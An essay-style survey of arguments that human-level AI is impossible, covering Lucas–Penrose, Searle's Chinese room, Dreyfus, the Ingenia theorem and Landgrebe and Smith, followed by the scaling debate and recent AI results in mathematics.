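In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Artemov (2026) attacks the argument in a different way, by arguing that arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Gödel expressed consistency as a single formula stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements, one for each number. He gives a procedure that writes a proof of each statement, and a finite proof, using only the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the procedure always works. He concludes that this "dismantles" the Lucas–Penrose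 argument. His interpretation goes against the usual one, and it would answer the argument only in part, because Gödel's single formula remains unprovable and Lucas could still point to it.

### Penrose's argument

Penrose tried to avoid the need to inspect F. The version that Penrose (1996) defends, in a reply to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, begins with a mathematician who supposes "I am F". This is shorthand for the claim that F contains every method of proof that people can use, at least in principle. The argument then runs:

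1. If I am F, then F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, because I trust my own methods of proof.
2. Adding the true statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which are exactly what F′ contains.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

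Chalmers considers this argument much better than Lucas's, because it doesn't require anyone to examine a vast system and see that it is sound. He thinks its weak point is the mathematician's certainty that they are sound. To show this, he constructs a sentence that means "I do not believe this sentence". A believer who is certain of being sound can reason that believing the sentence would make it false, so a sound believer does not believe it. The believer concludes that the sentence is true and so believes it, which is a contradiction. No step in this reasoning assumes that the believer is a computer. Chalmers, who credits the idea largely to Daryl McCullough, concludes that the certainty, not the assumption "I am F", produces the contradiction in Penrose's argument too.

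Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if the mathematician claims to be sound only about statements that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers's sentence is not of that kind. The reply shows that trusting one's own soundness need not be contradictory, but not that people have the certainty Penrose's argument needs. If people are computers, Gödel's second theorem implies that they cannot prove their own soundness even about these statements, so a critic can still hold that people are computers and deny that they have this certainty.

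Penrose argues that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that what matters is the ideal they are aiming at. He warns that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But mathematics can be reliable enough for science even if mathematicians sometimes accept a falsehood. *Shadows of the Mind* itself contained a mistake about the statement that Gödel used in his first theorem. The logician Solomon Feferman and two other readers pointed it out, and Penrose corrected it in later printings. He says, plausibly, that the mistake did not affect his main argument, but it does show that someone can be confident and wrong about this subject.

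Most scholars reject the Lucas–Penrose argument. *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of the logician's work, reports that he had technical objections to Penrose and thought Gödel's theorem had "nothing decisive to contribute". The more modest conclusion that survives, which Chalmers accepts, is that people do not use a method they can know to be sound. The same is true of modern AI systems, which have solved open mathematical problems even though they sometimes make mistakes and nobody can show that they are consistent.

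### Penrose's physics

Penrose expects a future theory connecting quantum mechanics with gravity to include physics that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this physics operates in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. For the proposal to work, delicate quantum states would have to last long enough in a warm brain to influence thought, and their collapse would have to follow a rule that no computer could reproduce.

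The evidence for this is weak. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states would last no more than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, at least ten billion times too short to matter to neurons. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. Researchers working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy later looked for the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravity-driven collapse predicts. They did not find it, which counts against that version of the theory. In a 2024 study, rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that stabilizes microtubules. This is some evidence that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but it is not evidence that they do anything a computer couldn't simulate.

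Penrose says he has reasons for his physics besides Gödel's theorem, but Chalmers thinks readers who reject the Gödelian argument have little reason to accept the physics.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem uses Gödel's method for a narrower purpose. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that can either answer a question or decline to. They define three properties:

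- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trusts* it if they all assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, be trusted to be accurate, and always match human ability. In the simplest version of the proof, the system's job is to say whether computer programs always finish. They write a program that gives the system the program's own code to judge. If the system answers that the program always finishes, the program runs for ever; otherwise the program stops at once. An accurate system can't answer that the program finishes, because that would make the answer false, so the program finishes. People who trust the system to be accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the system can't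 give them that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. A system that is merely well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities are roughly right, also fails on some programs. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to prove people superior to AI.

People do not meet the conditions either. Suppose a mathematician called Ada never gives a false answer and her colleagues trust her. They ask, "Will Ada answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", she is wrong, because she has just answered "no". If she says "yes", she is also wrong, because she did not answer "no". She has to stay silent, and the correct answer is then "no", as all her colleagues can see. Ada therefore lacks human-level reasoning by this definition, despite being human. Real people avoid the problem only by making mistakes, and a machine that is occasionally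 wrong can avoid it the same way.

The definition requires one system to match every person on every problem, including problems that someone designed with that system in mind. That standard is much stricter than doing most jobs as well as a typical professional. The theorem is a good reason to doubt any company that promises a machine with all three properties, but not a reason to expect machines to be worse than people at law or engineering.

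### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never mentions this, by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

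Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in, recognizing them only by shape. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the symbols he sends out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, and that running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.

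The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the stored information, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. A defender of the reply can say that his head now contains a second system whose understanding he does not share. Searle considers this absurd and says it assumes what it needs to prove. But his own answer depends heavily on intuition, and the scale of the task makes that intuition less trustworthy. If a program needed a trillion steps to produce each word, a person doing one step per second would take more than 30,000 years to write one word.

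Both sides can accept that the machine performs well. Searle assumes that its answers are perfect. He extends the argument to a robot that walks and hammers nails, and to a simulation of every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. In both cases he accepts that the machine succeeds but denies that it understands. He also says that a machine could think, since people are machines, and that an artificial one could do so if it had the same causal powers as a brain. If he is right, a machine could translate just as well without understanding either language, though its lack of understanding might matter a great deal morally.

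### Turing's other replies

Turing thought sustained questioning was a reasonable way to find out whether a machine had merely learned its answers like a parrot. He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" wouldn't do either because nobody wants to be compared to one. Searle would not accept passing this examination as proof of understanding, since his Chinese room could pass it too, but it would still be good evidence of performance.

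Turing also discussed claims that no machine could be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He suspected that people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. In 1842 Ada Lovelace had written that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people who doubt this forget that someone can know some facts without having worked out all their consequences.

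Another objection was that nerves respond continuously, whereas digital computers work in separate steps. Turing compared the problem to having a digital computer imitate another kind of calculating machine that gives slightly inexact answers. If asked for π, the digital computer could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

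The objection from telepathy troubled Turing most, and he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. In his example, a telepathic man correctly names the suits of 130 cards out of 400, while a computer guessing at random gets 104 right. Telepathy, if real, would therefore directly affect performance. Later researchers have not established that it exists.

### Dreyfus and tacit skill

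Dreyfus's objection concerns ordinary competence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticized programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. These included chess programs, early automatic translators, and the General Problem Solver, which looked for steps to reduce the difference between the current situation and a goal. In a later edition he added Schank's story programs and SHRDLU, which could discuss and move simulated toy blocks.

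Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly do not work by following rules. An experienced driver sees that a junction is dangerous without consulting a list of warning signs. A programmer who tries to write the list must also write rules about when each rule applies, and then rules for applying those. The program would also need countless facts too obvious for anyone to mention. Dreyfus asked if Schank's restaurant program could determine whether the waitress walked to the table forwards or backwards, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear.

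Turing agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver may know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do if both appear together. He denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works, as in "if you pinch him he will squeak". Human behaviour may follow such laws even if no set of rules covers every situation.

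The same distinction applies to systems that learn from examples. A neural network follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody gives it rules for behaving in restaurants. Turing had suggested building a "child machine" and educating it, and he expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it. Learning systems therefore support Dreyfus's criticism of handwritten rules but undermine the claim in his book's title, *What Computers Can't Do*. Language models can easily answer his questions about the waitress and the customer, although they have no direct experience of restaurants.

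In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus worried that neural networks would generalize from examples in the wrong way unless they shared human needs and had something like a human body. Language models show that a body is less necessary for conversation and written work than he expected. His worry remains more plausible for physical skills, where robots have made slower progress.

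Machines can also match skilled people without copying their methods. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that grandmasters don't play this way.

### Which arguments would limit performance

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies objections to digital consciousness and places the Gödelian argument among those about inputs and outputs. If the argument were sound, people could give some answers that no computer could. Searle's argument is about whether a computer that gives the right answers understands them.

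| Argument | Would it limit performance if sound? | What it would apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Yes, on at least one mathematical question per machine | Consistent machines that follow definite rules |
| Penrose | Yes, in mathematics and perhaps more widely | Computers, but not devices that use the brain's supposed special physics |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | Yes, on problems designed around the system | Systems that never err and that people trust |
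| Searle | No | Understanding in anything that merely runs a program |
| Dreyfus | Yes, in many everyday tasks | Mainly programs built from handwritten rules |

Only Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is proved, and its conditions rule out people as well as machines. Dreyfus's argument would matter most to employers, because it concerns the ordinary judgement that most jobs require. To establish a barrier in principle from it, a critic would have to show that machines cannot learn such judgement from examples either.

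## The case that human behaviour cannot be learned or modelled

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that no machine can learn to behave like a person from examples in any practical amount of time. They accept that human thinking is a kind of computation, so some program would behave as people do, but they argue that the search for it is hopeless. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, but they think nobody can write or train such a program, because mathematics cannot adequately describe systems like the brain.

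### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by training it on records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. The records contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

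To state the problem exactly, they write each situation s as a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat random choice. The margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If that power is 2 and situations are 1,000 digits long, an advantage of one in a million is enough. Ingenia's chance of success only has to stay above a limit of the same kind, so it can sometimes fail.

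The standard is therefore extremely low. The *Ingenia theorem* is that the problem is intractable all the same.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, a standard technique for showing that a problem is hard. It shows that anyone with a fast solution to the problem could also quickly solve another problem that is already known to be hard. Here the other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a supply of strings of n binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

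- Some fast program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly.
- No program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Its probability of being right is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which case holds. If c is one half and the strings have 10,000 digits, the second case allows an advantage of at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ over a coin toss. Perfect order can be hard to tell from almost complete disorder. For example, a message in a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, even though a short program that contains the key can reproduce it exactly. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

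The reduction runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the strings and labels from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, as though the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh strings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, because M may often fail, and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

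If a perfect program exists, M will sooner or later produce one that beats a coin toss. If none exists, no program that M produces can do noticeably better than a coin toss. So the final answer is almost always right, and every step is fast. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist. Like most proofs of this kind, this one relies on an unproven conjecture that most computer scientists believe, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

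Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that an AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that look human-like only because the tests are too easy, and say these systems go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also think that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one ability at a time, because anyone who could quickly assemble the parts would have solved the whole problem.

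### Human behaviour, or any behaviour at all

The problem is in step 2. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the strings and labels in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle need not resemble anything that people do. A method could learn very well from human behaviour and still fail on these puzzles, and that failure would not matter to Ingenia. The reduction works only if M can learn from any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the appendix to the original paper does require M to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement, however, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

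Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Such structure can make a hard problem easy, so proving that the general problem is hard doesn't show that a particular case is. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether each item on a list can be labelled "true" or "false" in a way that meets a set of conditions. No known method solves every case quickly, but a fast method exists if each condition involves only two items.

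Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would rule out things that machines have already learned. Its steps would be just as valid if "human behaviour" meant the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image classifiers. Yet neural networks have labelled those photographs well since AlexNet in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that labelling ImageNet falls well short of human vision, and that such networks fail more demanding tests. That answer would not apply to Guerzhoy's simpler example, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A program can do this by adding up the pixel values, however large the image, so a proof implying that no machine can learn to do it must contain a mistake.

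The theorem covers only examples that a computer can generate quickly, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. It excludes very little, since even a program that types random letters satisfies it. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in stronger terms, saying that the sun would die out before machine learning produced AGI, but they gave no new proof that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. They also make a separate argument about explanation, reported in an article from Radboud University in the Netherlands, where both work. They compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. The comparison is a fair warning to psychologists who treat language models as theories of the mind, but it is not an objection to the models' performance, since a harbour master with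 an accurate tide table can bring ships in safely without knowing about the moon's gravity.

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. Given enough time, a person can compute a cryptographic hash by hand, scrambling a message in a way that is practically impossible to reverse. A learner who saw only the messages and the scrambled results would probably never work out the procedure. Guerzhoy replies that the task gets easier if the records include the person's working. The learner may also have seen the procedure already, because there are published programs for the hashes that people know how to compute. A human onlooker couldn't work out the procedure from the results either.

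The theorem also concerns imitation, and a machine can fail to imitate people because it is too good at arithmetic, as in Turing's game. Even if a sound proof showed that machines cannot learn to imitate people, they might still be able to do the same jobs in their own way, perhaps by learning through trial and error instead of from human records. Imitation and performance are closer in conversation or childcare, where doing well mostly means doing what a sensible person might do.

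The claim that no physical process can produce human-level language in a practical amount of time is hard to reconcile with the belief that the mind is physical, because physical processes on Earth produced people. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, concludes that anyone who holds both views must either reject the conjecture about hard problems on which such arguments depend or accept that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Such luck is possible, but having to assume it is a strong reason to doubt the argument.

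Children also pose a problem for this argument, because they learn to speak and behave from a few years of examples, with help from an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to try some patterns before others. Engineers can give machines such biases too. AlexNet's design, for instance, is based on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Nobody knows whether engineers can find a bias that suits all human behaviour, and the Ingenia theorem doesn't settle the question.

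### Turing's Wager

Turing described a similar difficulty in 1950. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that responded to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number. Later writers called this Turing's Wager and extended it to the brain. They reasoned that if observers cannot predict the replies of such a small program, nobody will work out a detailed mathematical model of a brain in a reasonable time, which Turing had put at "say a thousand years".

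Turing's argument was about laws of behaviour, which he distinguished from rules of conduct. His program followed exact laws that an observer could not find, so failing to find laws of human behaviour would not show that there are none.

The wager looks safe for programs of that sort, since modern cryptography depends on something similar. But such a program can give unrelated replies to two numbers that differ by one, whereas people usually behave in similar ways in similar situations. This is why friends can often predict each other's behaviour. Engineers also do not have to recover the brain's own program, and Turing himself planned to educate a machine instead.

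### Systems without adequate models

Landgrebe and Smith set out their argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025), and defended it again in October 2026. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in equations, from "complex systems". In their sense, a nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs normally and becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. The parts of a complex system affect one another in changing ways, and several forces act on them at once. Energy flows through the system and keeps it from settling down. Its behaviour depends on context, and even the range of states it can be in changes over time. Landgrebe and Smith count every living thing as a complex system, including the human brain. Their argument is roughly:

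1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Faster computers would not help, because what is missing is a model of what the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, such as language models, which produce mostly correct syntax. They deny that anyone could extend such models to everything the brain does.

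### A gamble that ruins most players

Their mathematical argument centres on *non-ergodic* processes. A process is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all possible histories. In an idealized bottle of water at rest, you would learn the same thing by following a single molecule for long enough as by taking a snapshot of all the molecules at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, so a single history can be badly misleading.

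Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The two averages are:

- Growth per round, averaged over all players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05
- Growth per round along one long history: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

After two rounds, a player who started with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36, all equally likely. The average is £110.25, growth of 5 percent per round, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. Only about 14 percent of players are ahead by then, and a few very large fortunes account for the high average.

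To connect this with machine learning, Landgrebe and Smith point to the quantity that training reduces, the model's average error on a set of n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. A low average error on the examples reliably predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution. A model that has learned to predict a shop's sales, for example, may do badly once a rival opens next door. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always changes in this way, because conversations create new contexts and people's intentions keep shifting, so no set of examples can adequately represent what comes next.

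Their own example shows a gap in this reasoning. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its rule is easy to learn. A learner who watched a single player for 1,000 rounds would know both multipliers and could estimate the probability of each to within about three percentage points. The learner could then work out that the average grows while most players go broke, and advise people not to play. This is possible because only the player's wealth is non-ergodic. The multipliers come from the same distribution in every round, so past rounds remain a good guide to future ones. A process can therefore be non-ergodic even though what the learner needs to know stays the same.

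Landgrebe and Smith say that the simple gamble does not generalize to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. That may be true, but their argument then depends on a different claim, that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn. No theorem about non-ergodic processes establishes this. Landgrebe and Smith admit that machines have largely learned one such pattern, grammar. There must be many others, or people could not understand each other.

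A shift in the distribution also removes the statistical guarantee of success without making failure certain. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of coping with the traffic in Naples, but most visitors manage.

### Three objections to simulating a brain

Landgrebe and Smith use similar reasoning against the argument from physics, that a universal computer could simulate a brain. They raise three objections:

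- The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and modern physics has adequate models mostly for artificial or highly idealized situations.
- A simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, and nobody can obtain these.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict what happens in an open environment.

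The principle is unproven, but incomplete models in physics do not show that it is false. The number of particles is a serious problem for copying a particular brain atom by atom. But human-level performance does not require a copy of any particular person, and a simulation might not need to track individual particles. Weather simulations, for example, do not track individual air molecules. They diverge from the actual weather within a couple of weeks, but they still produce realistic weather.

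The objection about a single history sets a standard that people do not meet. A person's brain also follows one path through one history, and nobody can reliably predict what an open environment will do next. A simulated brain would be at human level even if it coped with surprises no better than the original.

### Coping without a complete model

Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They also say that the brain is physical. So at least one physical system copes with novelty without a complete model of the world, which means that such a model is not always necessary.

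In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, argues that people always act on partial models and have to, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. Landgrebe and Smith's book calls for self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that it would be more sensible to ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

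Rapaport also finds that the book moves between claiming that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems and claiming that nobody ever could. The book's evidence mostly supports the weaker claim. Its support for the stronger one comes partly from citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as ruling out the revolution in mathematics this would require. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about calculus. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

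Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never demanded perfection. In their view, nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. They would probably add that a brain copes because it is itself a complex system, not because it runs a mathematical model. A computer has only its model, so gaps that don't affect a brain could make a computer fail. This argument is better than the one from non-ergodicity because it gives a reason why brains might have an advantage over computers even though both are physical.

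But the argument assumes that no partial model can be good enough, which Rapaport disputes. Engineers can train a neural network without understanding how a parrot's or a person's brain works. Landgrebe and Smith regard the trained network as a huge implicit model that can handle only patterns from its training material. They predict that machines will fail tests that are constantly renewed with material unavailable during training, which researchers can check. AI systems have already solved open mathematical problems, whose solutions could not have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, and that looking after small children in a playground or thinking of a witty reply to a heckler would be a fairer test. That may be so, but a machine's failure at these would show only what that machine could not do. Landgrebe and Smith likewise do not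 count poor results on existing tests as evidence that AGI is impossible.

### What a sound proof would need

A proof that human-level performance is impossible must first define that performance mathematically. Guerzhoy considers this one of the main barriers to repairing the Ingenia theorem, because nobody has an exact description of how human behaviour depends on the situation. The definition would have to include enough structure to distinguish human behaviour from an arbitrary source of data.

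The proof would then have to show that the task is hard in the situations people actually face, since a task can be hard in the worst case but easy in ordinary ones. It would also have to rule out approximate solutions and cover every method, including learning methods whose biases happen to suit human behaviour. Turing's proof about the limits of digital computers is general in this way, because he defined the machines exactly and showed that every one of them fails. Rapaport writes that Landgrebe and Smith cite a proof of that kind as an example of the mathematical impossibility they mean, but do not supply one for AGI.

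The hardest requirement is that the proof must not rule out people. If it covered every physical system, it would imply that brains cannot do what they already do. If it covered only computers, it would have to depend on something useful that brains do and computers cannot, which Penrose tried to identify. A proof that suitable programs exist but are too hard to find would have to account for how evolution and childhood produce capable adults. Guerzhoy thinks that if a machine with human-level language ever appears, someone will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves it is possible. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it will appear.

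## Whether present methods will fall short

Someone can reject every proof that human-level performance is impossible and still expect present methods to fall short of it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers for a report published in March 2025. Of these, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches, by training larger models on more data with more computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

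The survey is a weak guide to the end of 2026, partly because it is old and partly because respondents had to decide what counted as a current approach. A few years ago, scaling mostly meant training bigger neural networks to predict text. Developers now also train models by trial and error, rewarding them for solving problems, and let them reason at length and use tools before they answer. So a researcher who said bigger text predictors would never be enough could be right even if systems built around text predictors match people.

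### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun still calls language models a dead end, and he now heads AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative. He has a financial interest in the question, as do the companies that sell language models. In April 2026 he said that people mistake these systems' skill with language for intelligence, when the systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

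His main complaint is that they act without being able to predict what their actions will do. A world model, as he defines it, takes the current state of the world, s, and an imagined action, a, and predicts the next state:

s′ = f(s, a)

A system that has a good f can plan:

1. It imagines several possible sequences of actions.
2. It uses f to work out, step by step, where each sequence would lead.
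3. It carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

A waiter with a full tray does something like this before squeezing between two tables. LeCun wants to train such models on images, video, audio and scientific data as well as text.

Defenders of language models can reply that predicting text already requires some knowledge of how the world works. Continuing "She let go of the glass and" sensibly requires knowing roughly what happens to a dropped glass. Researchers can test how useful that knowledge is for planning, and results on screen-based tasks have improved quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which early choices affect much later fights, to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that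 the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. It's hard to see how a system could get these results without predicting the effects of its actions fairly well. But games have exact rules and actions on a computer can often be undone, so these results are weak evidence of how well models would plan in physical settings such as kitchens.

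In talks in 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. If each word has a probability e of sending the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 words but about one in 22,000 for 10,000 words. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that nothing corrects an error has become less realistic, because current models can reread their work, run tests on it and start again.

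### Learning on the job

Another gap is that most models stop learning when their training ends. Their weights stay fixed, so anything they learn later has to fit into the text they are working with or into notes that the harness saves. GPT-5 scored zero on the ability to retain new learning in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Epoch AI built a test called EBR-bench to measure whether models learn from experience. In it, a model repeatedly plays a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. A person would usually play the tenth game better than the first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learn in this way.

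This may be the most serious gap for many jobs, since much of an experienced employee's value comes from knowing one particular firm. But the barrier looks practical, because developers can already retrain a model on records of its own work. Retraining is expensive and can damage what the model learned earlier, but nobody has shown that better notes or cheaper retraining couldn't solve the problem.

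*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes a broader case against scaling. Bakshi, a lawyer, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 properties that any general intelligence would supposedly need. One is that symbols must connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Bakshi argues that the properties belong to different levels of description and can't be reduced to one another, so progress on one doesn't carry over to the rest. That conclusion doesn't follow. A mint makes money by stamping metal, even though nobody can define money in terms of chemistry. One training process might likewise produce several properties that need separate descriptions, as evolution apparently did.

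### The case for scaling

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs, only for simpler programs that used more computation to search or learn to outperform them. On this view, researchers don't need to work out which ability is missing, because trying to build it in by hand is usually a mistake.

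A regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 made the idea more precise. They measured a language model's loss, L, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text, and found that it falls smoothly as the computation used in training, C, increases:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much, or about a million times. Even so, models gained striking new abilities from small reductions in loss. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "deep learning worked, got predictably better with scale". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

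However, the formula covers only text prediction. It doesn't predict which abilities appear at which loss, or whether learning on the job is among them. Sutton himself does not think the bitter lesson favours language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticized them for learning from what people have written rather than from the results of their own actions. People can therefore agree that using more computation works best in the long run and still disagree about how to use it.

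### Mathematics

The strongest evidence that present methods are not close to their limit comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and the hardest of them, Tier 4, can take a specialist weeks. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check and that is hard to guess. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. Latent Space reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4 and 99.9 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Tier 4 is now too easy to distinguish the best models.

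The test problems had known answers, but AI systems have also settled questions that nobody had been able to answer. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 sharply limits how far the true count can be from that estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

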